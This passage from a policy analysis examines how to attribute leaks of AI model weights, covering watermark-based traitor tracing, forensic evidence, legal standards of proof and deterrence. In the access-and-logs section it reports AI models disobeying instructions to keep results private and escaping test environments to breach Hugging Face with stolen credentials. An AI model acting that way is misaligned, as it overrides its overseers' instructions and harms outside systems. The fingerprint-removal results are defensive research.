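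Nasery and colleagues did not report a test of quantisation, which matters because miqu leaked in quantised form. *FPEdit* (2025) reports that its fingerprints worked almost perfectly after 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation. The fingerprints in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) also withstood quantisation, and most of its marked models kept them after fine-tuning. Some methods are much more fragile. In tests reported in *CTCC* (2025), the fingerprint from a rival method, HashChain, failed even when the marked model made up 80% of a merge.

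### How traitor tracing works

All these fingerprints can show that a leaked file is a particular developer's model, but not whose copy it is if every recipient received the same file. Meta gave LLaMA to as many as 4,000 outside recipients, so identifying the model would have done little to narrow the search for the source of the leak.

Traitor tracing solves this by giving each recipient a differently marked copy. In outline, it works as follows:

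1. The developer generates a long string of 0s and 1s for each recipient and records it in a register.
2. The developer builds each string into that recipient's copy, either through small changes to the weights or through a particular selection of planted answers. Each 0 or 1 is one mark.
3. If a copy leaks, an investigator reads the string out of it.
4. The investigator scores every string in the register by how closely it agrees with the leaked one, and names a recipient only if the score passes a threshold.

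The personal download link reported in the LLaMA torrent would have served the same purpose more crudely. Miqu's watermark may have too, if it differed from customer to customer.

Recipients may try to defeat the system by comparing copies. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) explains the problem with a film distributor who sends marked copies to several reviewers. If the reviewers combine scenes from their copies, the result may not match any one copy exactly. A suitable code still lets the distributor identify at least one of them, as long as there are no more colluders than the code was designed to handle. The distributor can't count on identifying the whole group, since the colluders could leak one person's copy unaltered.

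These codes assume that colluders can find a mark only where their copies differ. If all their copies have a 1 at some position, they can't find the mark there, and the 1 stays in the leaked copy.

### Tardos codes

The Hungarian mathematician Gábor Tardos published the best-known code of this kind in 2003. *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* (Charpentier, Fontaine and colleagues, 2010) describes how it works. For each position in the string, the developer draws a secret probability and gives each recipient a 1 with that probability, so 1s are common at some positions and rare at others.

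Sharing a rare symbol with the leaked copy is stronger evidence than sharing a common one, so it earns more points. Suppose only one recipient in ten has a 1 at some position. A recipient with a 1 gains 3 points if the leaked copy also has a 1 there, and loses 3 if it has a 0. A recipient with a 0 gains or loses only a third of a point. Over thousands of positions, an innocent recipient's gains and losses roughly cancel out. The colluders' scores rise on average, because every symbol in the leaked string came from at least one of them.

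Tardos's original construction needs about

m = 100 × c² × ln(1/e)

marks, where c is the largest number of colluders it must withstand, e is the chance of accusing a given innocent recipient, and ln is the natural logarithm. For five colluders and an error of one in a million, c² is 25 and ln(1,000,000) is about 13.8, so the formula gives about 34,500. Tardos rounds the logarithm up to the next whole number, 14, which makes it exactly 35,000.

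The constant of 100 is very cautious. With 35,000 marks and the scoring rule above, an innocent recipient's score would typically differ from zero by about 190 points, while the five colluders would average about 4,500. Later researchers used this gap to design much shorter codes.

The one-in-a-million chance of a false accusation applies to each innocent recipient separately, so with 4,000 recipients the chance of accusing at least one innocent person could reach 0.4 per cent. Lowering that chance to one in a million would take about 55,000 marks. The number of colluders matters more, because doubling it quadruples the length of the code.

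### Tests on AI models

In *ZK-Trace*, Karim, Raichur and colleagues (2026) applied Tardos codes to small models that classify interference with satellite navigation signals. They simulated ten monitoring stations, each with its own marked copy, and ran a parallel test on models that classify images. The system traced all 160 unmixed copies and 712 of 720 mixtures of two copies, and it never identified an innocent station as a source. One version, designed for two colluders, used 512 marks. Tardos's original formula would require more than 2,700, even allowing a one-in-a-thousand chance of error.

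Karim and colleagues also tested deliberate attempts to remove the marks. The most damaging attack erased every mark they had placed in the weights. A different kind of mark survived two forms of that attack in 39 of 40 runs, but a third form erased it. Adding this mark also made the copies 4.8 to 6.1 percentage points less accurate, a loss that a commercial developer might not accept.

Nasery and colleagues simulated 2,048 recipients of a language model, planting each fingerprint in a random selection of copies. With about 500 fingerprints in each copy, they almost always identified at least one of three colluders. However, their colluders ran several copies side by side as a service and chose among the answers, whereas a leaker would usually post a single file. *BlackCATT* (2026) tested mixtures of the copies themselves. Ordinary marks did not reliably identify the colluders, but marks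 designed to withstand mixing mostly worked.

These results suggest that tracing can work against small groups. They don't show how well it would work on a leading model that someone has mixed, fine-tuned and quantised. Nasery and colleagues leave such combined attacks for future research.

### Why a mark cannot convict a recipient

In an ordinary scheme, the developer makes each customer's copy and can keep or recreate it. Even if an investigator correctly reads a leaked file and finds the string assigned to a particular customer, the developer could have posted the file and blamed that customer. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot tell whether a copy was leaked from the developer's server or by its recipient.

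This uncertainty matters little when a film studio traces a pirated film, since the studio has no obvious reason to pirate its own work. A ban on open release, however, gives a developer a reason to leak its own weights. If it did, the mark would support its denial, and the developer would both control the evidence for a false accusation and have the most to gain from one. Even a one-in-a-million chance of a false match would not change this, because that figure covers only coincidental matches.

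The developer may also control the scoring. Charpentier and colleagues showed that a dishonest provider who had found a leaked copy could frame an innocent buyer by changing the secret probabilities afterwards. In a simulation with 1,000 marks and three colluders, altering 20 to 30 per cent of the probabilities raised innocent buyers' scores above the colluders' original scores. A judge who looked only at the altered probabilities would see nothing wrong. An enforcer should therefore ask whether the developer had lodged the probabilities and the register with someone else before sending out any copies. Karim and colleagues use a cryptographic version of this safeguard, which stops the developer from swapping strings in the register later but not from leaking a customer's copy.

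### Asymmetric fingerprinting

In 1996, Birgit Pfitzmann, a German cryptographer, and a colleague proposed a solution called asymmetric fingerprinting. The developer and the recipient produce the marked copy together, using a secret that the recipient contributes, and only the recipient gets the finished copy. If that copy leaks, the developer can still identify the recipient and prove the match to a judge. Because the developer could not have made the copy alone, the recipient can no longer claim that the developer had the same file.

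Some versions required the accused buyer to take part in the trial procedure. Pfitzmann and Sadeghi treat this as a disadvantage in *Anonymous Fingerprinting with Direct Non-repudiation*. It would be serious after an international leak, because the suspect might be abroad and refuse to cooperate.

Tardos codes make the task harder, because each recipient's string has to follow probabilities that only the developer may know. In Charpentier and colleagues' solution, the developer prepares a list of encrypted 0s and 1s in the right proportion for each position and publishes it where nobody can alter it later. The recipient picks an item from each list without seeing what the list contains, and the developer cannot see which item the recipient picked. The recipient's string therefore follows the secret probabilities, although neither side chose it.

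The developer then has to build the string into the copy without reading it. Charpentier and colleagues propose doing this with encryption that allows calculations on hidden values. The developer computes the marked copy in encrypted form, and only the recipient can decrypt it. Through a similar blind selection, the developer learns only part of each recipient's string. That part is enough to list suspects for a judge but not to recreate anyone's copy.

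Charpentier and colleagues designed their protocol for content such as images. It is unclear whether anyone has built a working equivalent for the weights of a large model. The two model-tracing systems with the most detailed results do not provide one, because the owner chooses and inserts all the fingerprints in Nasery and colleagues' system, and the server issues every marked copy in Karim and colleagues' system. Adapting the protocol would require encrypted calculations on a very large file. The developer would also need to check that the marks had not damaged the model, without being allowed to see the finished version.

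### A traced copy and a decision to leak

Even a perfect asymmetric scheme would only show whose copy leaked. If it was a contractor's, the marks would be the same whether the contractor acted alone, had the file stolen or posted it at a manager's request, although the developer's responsibility would range from none to full.

A file without a recipient's mark is also ambiguous. It may have come from inside the company, since the developer keeps an unmarked original, or a recipient may have removed the marks. Developers could reduce this doubt by also marking the copies on their own servers. Investigators might then be able to trace a leaked file to a particular data centre or team, and would know whose access logs and messages to ask for. They still could not tell from the mark whether anyone in charge had approved the leak.

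## Telling a decision from carelessness or theft

A mark in a leaked file may lead investigators to a particular copy, but they still have to find out why that copy became public. The best evidence of a decision is a message or a witness showing that someone in charge wanted the leak or knew it was coming. Most other evidence fits more than one explanation, so it can only make a deliberate leak somewhat more or less likely.

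### The order of inquiry

Investigators should establish what happened before they ask who wanted it. If they start with motive, it may bias how they interpret the other evidence, and the developer's systems may meanwhile delete old logs on schedule. The table lists the lines of inquiry in order and shows what to expect under each explanation. Carelessness and theft overlap, because a thief may get in through a gap left by carelessness, so the last column describes a thief who had to defeat reasonable precautions.

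| Evidence | Deliberate leak | Carelessness | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could reach the weights | The source has a link to someone in charge | Many people had access, some without needing it | Few people had access, and the thief used a stolen password, a software flaw or a trusted position |
| Access and transfer logs | An authorised account copied the file, with no ordinary reason for doing so | Records were patchy long before the leak | The logs show unusual logins, unfamiliar machines or tampering |
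| Controls | Someone loosened them shortly before the leak | They had fallen short of the developer's policy for months or years | They met the policy, and the thief got past them |
| Who gained | The developer or its government gained, and expected to | Any gain was a surprise | The thief gained, or a rival did |
| What staff say | Some of them knew or received hints beforehand | Some had warned about poor security | The leak surprised them |
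| What the developer did next | It condemned the leak but made little effort to find the source | It delayed, or played down its own lapse | It called in the police or outside investigators |

### Access and logs

How much an inquiry can achieve depends on how many people had access to the weights. Investigators can interview five people and examine all their devices, but they can't do that with 4,000. A long access list makes an innocent explanation more plausible, since anyone on it could have acted alone, but it would also make a deliberate leak harder to detect.

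The official list of people with access may be too short. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, published in November 2026, reports that anybody who could access OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many company projects. The article concerns research information, not weights, but it shows why investigators should test who could open a file instead of relying on an organisation chart.

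Anyone investigating a leak should also consider whether the developer's own AI models caused it. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried*, an unreleased OpenAI model ignored instructions to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results on GitHub. Benchmark results are far less sensitive than weights, but these were confidential and became public without any person deciding to release them.

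Good logs show which account copied a file, when, and where it went, but not who was using the account. A thief with an employee's stolen password looks like that employee in the logs, and a guilty employee can claim that someone stole the password.

Hugging Face had a similar problem after the break-in of July 2026, when its logs showed what the intruder had done but were a poor guide to whether anyone had intended it. Its staff analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and worked out how the intruder had moved through the company's systems, according to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*. They could tell that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack, but not which model was behind it. Days later OpenAI said its own models had done it while looking for the answers to a test. The agents had used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws,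 which would normally suggest a determined human attacker. Yet Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol escaped test environment, breached Hugging Face during evaluation* (2026) reports.

### Loosened controls and ignored warnings

The developer's own security policy is a useful standard, because the developer can't easily call it unreasonable. Investigators should compare the policy with what staff actually did and check when any departure from it began. A control that a manager switched off the week before the leak deserves more attention than a gap that had been open for two years.

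Even a late change may have an ordinary explanation. Staff loosen controls to meet a launch date, move files to a new data centre, or give a customer early access. It helps to know who approved the change, what reason they wrote down at the time, and whether they had made similar exceptions before.

Long-standing weak security is better evidence of carelessness than of a decision to leak, even when managers have ignored repeated warnings. Five people familiar with OpenAI told NDTV that employees had been raising security concerns since before late 2022, including with top leaders and the board. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.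 If the employees are right, the company had a strong commercial reason for weak controls, unrelated to wanting a leak. Ignoring such warnings may well be reckless, but a deniable leak also requires a decision to let the weights out.

### Gain, testimony and the response

Sagar (2013) suggests in *Creaky Leviathan* that observers can often work out the source of a government leak by asking whose interests it serves. For example, several commentators concluded that the White House had leaked details of the American drone programme, and one senator said the aim was to make the president look tough. The method is less reliable for weights because a news story may flatter one official, whereas a free model benefits hobbyists, businesses, chipmakers and the developer's rivals.

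A benefit that the developer discovered only after the leak is also poor evidence of why the leak happened. Investigators need plans, forecasts or messages from before the leak that show someone expected to benefit.

Staff may know things that aren't in any log, such as a manager's remark that a leak wouldn't be so bad. But they may also have grievances, fear for their jobs, or mistake their own views for the company's. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former technical manager at OpenAI, warned its leaders that they were doing too little to keep out foreign actors. He says the company dismissed him for speaking up, which it denies, according to Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024). A witness in such a dispute may still be right, but messages written at the time are more valuable than later recollections.

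The developer's response is the easiest evidence for outsiders to see, but it is easy to misread. Portfolio reports that in April 2023 OpenAI's leaders told staff and the board about a hack. They did not tell the public because the hack had not affected customers' or partners' data, and they did not tell the FBI because they saw no threat to national security. So a company may keep quiet about a real intrusion. Slow disclosure is also ambiguous. Transformer estimates that OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose the GitHub incident.

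A response that puts the developer at risk is better evidence that it did not want a leak than a public complaint is. After OpenAI found a hidden recorder in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026, it used its own models to work out who had planted the device. Constantin (2026) reports in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* that federal agents arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October and that the company dismissed him the same day. A developer that had wanted a leak would take a risk by inviting a criminal investigation of its own staff. But an honest developer might also hesitate to invite one, because investigators could uncover unrelated lapses.

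### Wilful blindness

A manager might avoid learning about a planned leak so that they can deny knowing about it later. American law deals with this through the doctrine of wilful blindness. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011).

SEB, a French manufacturer, held an American patent on a fryer whose outside stayed cool. Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Says Willful Blindness Can Satisfy Knowledge Requirement For Induced Infringment* recounts that Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought one of these fryers and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then got an American patent attorney's opinion that it was free to sell the design, but didn't tell the attorney that it had copied SEB's fryer. SEB accused Pentalpha of inducing others to infringe the patent. A company is liable for inducement only if it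 knows that the acts it induces infringe a patent.

By eight votes to one, the Court held that wilful blindness counts as knowledge and that the evidence against Pentalpha was sufficient. Farella Braun + Martel's *Court Establishes Willful Blindness Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* quotes the two requirements:

- the defendant must "subjectively believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists";
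- the defendant must take "deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact".

The Court took the doctrine from criminal law and applied it to a civil case. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* notes that the ruling could affect all federal criminal cases that depend on knowledge. An American law against knowingly allowing a leak would therefore probably cover a wilfully blind manager. Courts in other countries may apply a different test.

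Both requirements are hard to meet. Suppose a security officer tells a manager that an engineer has copied the weights to a private drive and is talking about posting them. The manager says she doesn't want to hear any more and cancels the check on the engineer's account. She probably meets both requirements. Another manager hears general complaints about lax security and cancels an audit to save money. He knows a leak is possible but has no reason to think one is very likely, and he didn't cancel the audit to avoid learning of one. The warnings at OpenAI, as NDTV describes them, are closer to the second example.

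Developers often hire outside specialists after a security incident. If a developer withheld the access list or a crucial message from those specialists, as Pentalpha withheld information from its own attorney, investigators should ask why.

### Missing records

Courts have long drawn conclusions from a party's failure to produce evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them at trial, so the judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality.

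American federal courts are more cautious about electronic records in civil cases. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which took its present form in 2015, covers the loss of records that a party should have kept because it expected a lawsuit. If the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep them and nothing can replace them, the court may order measures to remedy the harm to the other side. The court may presume that the records were unfavourable only if it finds that the party intended to deprive the other side of them, so even gross carelessness isn't enough.

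The timing of a gap in the logs matters a great deal. A developer that never recorded downloads may have had poor security, but it destroyed no logs. If a developer's systems automatically erased logs after 30 days and nobody noticed the leak until day 40, the loss doesn't suggest intent either. Deletion looks much more suspicious if a manager orders it a day after the weights appear online. Investigators must also rule out a thief, who would have their own reasons to erase the logs.

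Even if a manager deliberately destroyed the logs, that doesn't prove the leak was deliberate. The manager may have wanted to hide that dozens of contractors had unrecorded access. A court could reasonably conclude that the logs would have hurt the developer's case, but they might have shown only carelessness.

### Why organisations condemn leaks they tolerate

A developer that denounces a leak and then does little about it may seem to have approved of it. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013) studies the same pattern in the United States government. Presidents routinely condemn leaks of classified information, but between 1917, when the Espionage Act was passed, and 2013, the government brought only about a dozen prosecutions over leaks to the media, eight of them under the Obama administration.

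The usual explanation is that leakers are hard to catch and that a trial might expose more secrets. Pozen considers this incomplete because the government also neglected easier remedies. Agencies can discipline an employee without a trial and with much less publicity. When he asked for records of such discipline against suspected media leakers, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Departments of Energy, State and the Treasury found none. He acknowledges that this doesn't prove no one was punished.

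Pozen argues that leaders benefit from a leaky government. They like to pass information to journalists anonymously, a practice known as planting. If the government punished every unauthorised leak, readers would assume that any unpunished leak was a plant. When it tolerates some unauthorised leaks, readers can't be sure which leaks are plants.

Many disclosures fall between a plant and an unauthorised leak, and Pozen calls these "pleaks". A senior official may talk to reporters without specific permission because superiors have tolerated it before. Some officials enable their subordinates to disclose information without instructing them to. An investigator who looks only for an order will miss such cases.

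Pozen judges how far a president authorised a disclosure by considering the source's closeness to the president, how well the disclosure fits the president's wishes, and whether the president would have approved of that person making it in that way. Investigators of a leak could ask the same questions about the person who posted the weights and the developer's leadership. The third will often count against tacit approval, because a company may tolerate engineers who gossip about products but would hardly tolerate one who gives away the model itself.

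Sagar doubts that the government tolerates leaks mainly by choice. Many leaks do it real damage, and he thinks legal, technological and political obstacles explain much of its restraint. If prosecutors routinely demanded journalists' records, for example, leakers would turn to publishers abroad. An AI developer faces comparable obstacles. The leaker may live in another country, and a lawsuit may draw more attention to the file or anger the programmers the company hopes to attract.

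Pozen's theory also depends on leaks being common enough that a planted one goes unnoticed, and leaks of major models are too rare for that. His point about neglected remedies applies better to model leaks. A developer that knows whose copy leaked can usually close the recipient's account or end the contract with little trouble, so a failure to do either needs an explanation. Outsiders can't see whether the developer took such steps, but an enforcer with the power to demand records can.

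### How often weights are stolen

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public theft of weights as of December 2025, and no theft since then was publicly known as of early December 2026. Nobody has confirmed a deniable leak either.

An enforcer can't infer from these two zeros which explanation is more common, because thieves and developers both have reason to hide what they did. The enforcer also needs to know what share of public leaks result from theft, which is different from how often theft occurs. There are too few known leaks to estimate that share, and among the developers involved, only NovelAI reported a break-in.

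Insiders sometimes take or seek secrets for their own purposes. ITPro's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage* reports that a jury found Linwei Ding guilty on 14 counts in early 2026. While working at Google, he had taken more than 2,000 pages about the chips and software Google uses to train and run large AI models. He was also secretly dealing with two Chinese technology companies and starting his own firm. Google had trusted him with access, and nothing suggests that it wanted him to take the documents.

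The engineer OpenAI dismissed in October is charged with using or attempting to use a device to intercept conversations. He is presumed innocent. Constantin reports that OpenAI says he took no weights, source code or customer data. Constantin also reports that, as of 14 October, prosecutors had not alleged a motive or any direction by a foreign government. NDTV later reported that he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to hire him for an AI startup in Saudi Arabia.

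None of these 2026 cases, nor any of the incidents in which OpenAI's models escaped their tests, is known to have involved stolen weights. They still make a company's innocent explanation of a future leak more credible, because they show that an employee with access may act against the company and that a model may do something nobody there ordered.

### A worked calculation

An investigator can use Bayes' rule to combine several weak pieces of evidence. They start with a probability that the leak was deliberate and adjust it with a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The ratio is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the leak were deliberate than if it were not. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, and a ratio below 1 counts against a deliberate leak.

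All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the investigator starts at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, and finds that:

- the developer had weak controls (ratio 2);
- it benefited from the leak (ratio 1.5);
- it never asked anyone to take the file down (ratio 3).

Multiplying the three ratios gives 9, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 9:9, a probability of 50 per cent.

Now suppose that the developer did send takedown requests. The table shows how much depends on the weight that the investigator gives them.

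| Takedown evidence | Its ratio | All three ratios multiplied | Final odds | Probability of a deliberate leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 3 | 9 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Request that counts against a deliberate leak | ⅓ | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Request that counts for nothing | 1 | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |

The bottom row may be the most realistic once a ban is in force. A takedown request takes almost no effort, so a guilty developer that knows the enforcer will look for one has good reason to send it. A request may therefore be weak evidence of innocence, though not sending one could still be suspicious.

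The result depends on the starting figure as much as on the evidence. With the same three ratios from the top row, a start of 2 per cent leads to about 16 per cent, and a start of 30 per cent leads to about 79 per cent. Since an investigator can't get a reliable starting figure from the public record, they should try several and report the range of results.

The ratio for weak controls also depends on how innocent leaks divide between carelessness and theft, because weak controls help to distinguish a deliberate leak from a theft but hardly distinguish it from a careless one. Suppose that controls are weak in 80 per cent of deliberate leaks, 85 per cent of careless ones and 25 per cent of thefts. If a quarter of innocent leaks come from carelessness and the rest from theft, controls are weak in 40 per cent of innocent cases, so the ratio is 2. If three-quarters come from carelessness, the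 figure rises to 70 per cent and the ratio falls to about 1.1.

Multiplying ratios also assumes that each piece of evidence adds something new. A badly run company may both have weak controls and forget to send takedown requests, so using both ratios in full can count the same bad management twice. If the ratio for the missing request should be only 1.5 once the investigator knows about the weak controls, the result drops from 50 to 33 per cent.

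Legal scholars disagree about whether courts should reason this way. Clermont, in *Death of Paradox*, describes probabilistic fact-finding as the prevailing but contested view. He prefers other tools, including belief functions, which let a fact-finder leave some belief unassigned when evidence is missing. Belief functions would suit an investigator who has no basis for the initial 10 per cent. Callen (1982), in *Notes on a Grand Illusion*, earlier set out limits on the use of Bayesian theory in evidence law. The calculation is safer as a check on an investigator's reasoning than as a finding of guilt. The standard of proof determines whether 25 or 50 per cent could justify any penalty.

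### Which way the evidence points for LLaMA and miqu

No ban existed at the time, which makes a deniable leak less likely in both cases, though a company might want deniability for other reasons. The table shows which explanation each of the main known facts favors, without assigning numbers.

| Case and fact | Which way it points | Why it is weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA: as many as 4,000 outside recipients | Towards a recipient acting alone, or carelessness | Meta's own staff had access too |
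| LLaMA: a download link reportedly left in the torrent | Towards a recipient's access | Meta has not confirmed it, and a link doesn't show who used it or why |
| LLaMA: some senior staff favoured open release | Slightly towards a deliberate leak | Legal and policy staff resisted, and nobody has linked any supporter of openness to the torrent |
| LLaMA: Meta benefited from the demand | Slightly towards a deliberate leak | Its leaders said that the demand surprised them |
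| LLaMA: Meta sent takedown requests | Slightly away from a deliberate leak | Requests are cheap, and Meta also had property to protect |
| LLaMA: no public action against the leaker, and no published reply to the senators | Slightly towards tolerance | Meta may have failed to identify the leaker, acted privately or replied privately |
| miqu: Mistral blamed a customer's employee | Away from a deliberate leak | Mistral had an interest in the claim and published no proof |
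| miqu: Mistral said that the copy was watermarked | Slightly away from a deliberate leak | It did not say whether the mark identified a customer |
| miqu: Mistral said that it had distributed the model "quite openly" | Towards carelessness | It was an old model, which may have needed less protection |
| miqu: Mistral asked for attribution, and no takedown request is known | Towards tolerance after the leak | Mistral may have accepted what it couldn't reverse |
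| miqu: Mistral received good publicity | Slightly towards a deliberate leak | It could have had similar publicity by releasing the model openly |

Private records could change this assessment considerably. Meta's download records might show whose link was in the torrent, if the link was genuine. Mistral's watermark records and its messages to the customer it blamed might show whether it had traced the copy before its chief executive spoke publicly. For either company, messages from before the leak would be the best evidence of whether anyone in charge expected it.

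## Punishing when the evidence is uncertain

Suppose a law punishes a leak only if the enforcer proves that someone in charge wanted or knowingly allowed it. A developer tempted to leak its weights would compare the benefit with the penalty and the chance of being caught. That chance may be low, because the best evidence is often missing. Accepting weaker evidence would catch more deliberate leaks, but it would also punish more developers that were careless or robbed.

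### Standards of proof

A standard of proof is how sure a court must be before it finds against someone. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about confining a man to a mental hospital, the U.S. Supreme Court described three standards and explained how each divides the risk of a mistake between the two sides.

| Standard | Typical American use | Who bears the risk of error |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities, or "preponderance of the evidence": more likely than not | Civil disputes over money | Both sides, roughly equally |
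| Clear and convincing evidence: well above more likely than not | Some civil claims of fraud, deportation, confinement in a mental hospital | Mostly the side making the claim |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal cases | Almost entirely the state |

Prison or a criminal fine for a leak would therefore require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a company suing over a leak would usually need only the balance of probabilities. Administrative penalties, which a regulator imposes without a criminal trial, are harder to classify. American federal agencies generally use the balance of probabilities in formal hearings, and the Supreme Court approved this in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981) even for a fraud charge that ended a man's career as an investment adviser. But deportation, which is also not a criminal penalty, requires the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence. Other countries have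 their own rules, so anyone drafting a ban should state the standard in the text.

Only the balance of probabilities has an agreed threshold, which is anything above 50 per cent. For illustration, we can set clear and convincing evidence at 75 per cent and proof beyond reasonable doubt at 95 per cent. An investigator who starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that a leak was deliberate would need evidence at least 27 times as likely after a deliberate leak as after an innocent one to reach 75 per cent, and 171 times as likely to reach 95 per cent. The three weak clues in the earlier example had a combined ratio of 9, which raises the probability to exactly 50 per cent, just short of the lowest standard.

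A regulator might ask for a lower standard of proof because intent is hard to prove. *Addington* gives this argument some support, because the Court rejected the criminal standard partly on the ground that psychiatric diagnosis is too uncertain for the state to meet it. But the Court also stressed that confinement in a hospital is not a punishment, and that criminal trials deal with "specific, knowable facts". Whether a manager approved a leak is that kind of fact, even if the records are gone.

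### Weighing the penalty against the gain

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to be better off than they would be doing something else. For someone who cares only about the average result, the law deters the offence if:

chance of proof × penalty > gain

If a developer would gain $100 million from a leak, net of losses such as future sales of the model, and the enforcer has a 20 per cent chance of proving intent, the penalty must exceed $500 million to deter the leak. At a 5 per cent chance, it must exceed $2 billion.

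The chance of proof is the combined chance of success at every step from the leak to the penalty. Suppose an enforcer opens a case after 80 per cent of deliberate leaks, obtains the decisive records in half of those cases, and persuades a court in half of the cases where it has them. The overall chance is then 20 per cent, even though each step succeeds at least half the time.

Penalties this large may exceed what the law allows. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Under a 3 per cent limit, a developer would need a turnover of nearly $17 billion to face a fine of $500 million. Even where the law allows such a fine, a smaller developer might be unable to pay it.

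The formula suggests that an enforcer could save money by investigating rarely and punishing severely, since halving the chance of proof and doubling the penalty leaves the expected penalty unchanged. Becker gives two reasons to doubt this. People who enjoy risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to a proportionally larger penalty, and he thought the evidence on serious crimes in the United States suggested that offenders enjoy risk. That evidence covers crimes such as robbery and burglary, so it may not apply to technology companies. Judges and juries may also be reluctant to convict if the punishment is very harsh. If doubling the fine to $1 billion halved the chance of proof to 10 per cent, the expected penalty would stay the same.

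It also matters who is punished. A manager who approves a leak may hope for a promotion or a rise in the value of their shares, while the company pays the fine. Becker points out that prison costs people more if they could earn more outside, so even a small chance of it might deter a highly paid executive. But imprisoning someone requires meeting the strictest standard of proof.

### How many innocent developers would be punished

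Suppose one leak in ten is deliberate, and the enforcer's test detects 60 per cent of deliberate leaks but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent ones. Out of 1,000 leaks, 100 would be deliberate, and the enforcer would punish 60 of them. It would also punish 45 of the 900 innocent ones. Of the 105 developers punished, 45 would be innocent, or about 43 per cent.

That result would meet the civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, because each punished developer was 57 per cent likely to be guilty. A court could apply that standard correctly every time and still be wrong in more than two cases out of five.

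The table shows how the result changes with other invented figures.

| Share of leaks that are deliberate | Deliberate leaks caught | Innocent leaks punished | Share of the punished who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 5% | 43% |
| 2% | 60% | 5% | 80% |
| 30% | 60% | 5% | 16% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.5% | 18% |

The stricter test in the bottom row condemns a tenth as many innocent developers, but it catches only a fifth of the guilty. Deterring a $100 million gain therefore takes a penalty above $500 million instead of about $167 million, so each innocent developer who is condemned would pay about three times as much.

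With no confirmed deliberate leaks to test against, no enforcer could fill in this table with real figures today.

If a treaty body had to decide whether to punish, its voting rule would affect both how often it punished wrongly and how often it failed to punish a real violation. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models four allies who vote on whether an attack has occurred and whether to retaliate, with two votes enough for retaliation. Across 13 combinations of assumptions about the allies' accuracy, they retaliated after a real attack about 92 per cent of the time on average. The average excludes a combination in which the allies were barely more accurate than chance.

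Voting could help with leaks too, if the members made mistakes independently. Suppose each of four members would condemn 60 per cent of deliberate leaks and 5 per cent of innocent ones. If two votes were needed to condemn a leak, the group would condemn about 82 per cent of deliberate leaks and about 1.4 per cent of innocent ones. In practice the members would probably read the same logs and investigator's report, so they would tend to make the same mistakes and gain much less from voting.

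### The imperfect-attribution model

In the calculations so far, the share of deliberate leaks is fixed, but in reality it depends on what developers expect the enforcer to do. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model this kind of interaction mathematically for cyberattacks.

The model has one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and decides whether to use it. The defender then sees a signal, which is all its evidence about whether an attack took place and who was behind it. It can retaliate against one suspect, several or none. The defender gains something by retaliating against the guilty party but is worse off if it retaliates against an innocent one.

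The defender can make three kinds of mistake:

- A false alarm is a perceived attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database, which turned out to be a test commissioned by the party in Michigan.
- A detection failure is an attack that the defender misses. Iran blamed faulty parts and incompetence, among other things, while the Stuxnet worm was wrecking its centrifuges.
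- Misidentification is blaming the wrong party. In 1998 the Pentagon initially attributed intrusions into its networks to Iraq, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

The defender retaliates if it is confident enough that a suspect is guilty. This threshold is something like a standard of proof, but it depends on what the defender stands to gain or lose instead of on the law. An attacker compares the gain with how much an attack would *increase* its chance of punishment, which improves on the simple formula above. If a developer had a 4 per cent chance of being punised even without leaking deliberately, and a 20 per cent chance if it did, leaking would add only 16 percentage points. To deter a leak, the penalty would then have to exceed $625 million instead of $500 million.

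### Why one likely culprit gives cover to others

In the model, suspicion of one party reduces suspicion of the others. Suppose a developer and one of its customers both hold a copy of the weights, and the evidence found after a leak is twice as likely if the developer leaked them as if the customer did. If the two were equally likely to leak beforehand, the probability that the developer is responsible is 67 per cent. If the customer was three times as likely to leak, that probability is only 40 per cent. An enforcer using the balance of probabilities would punish the developer in the first case but not the second.

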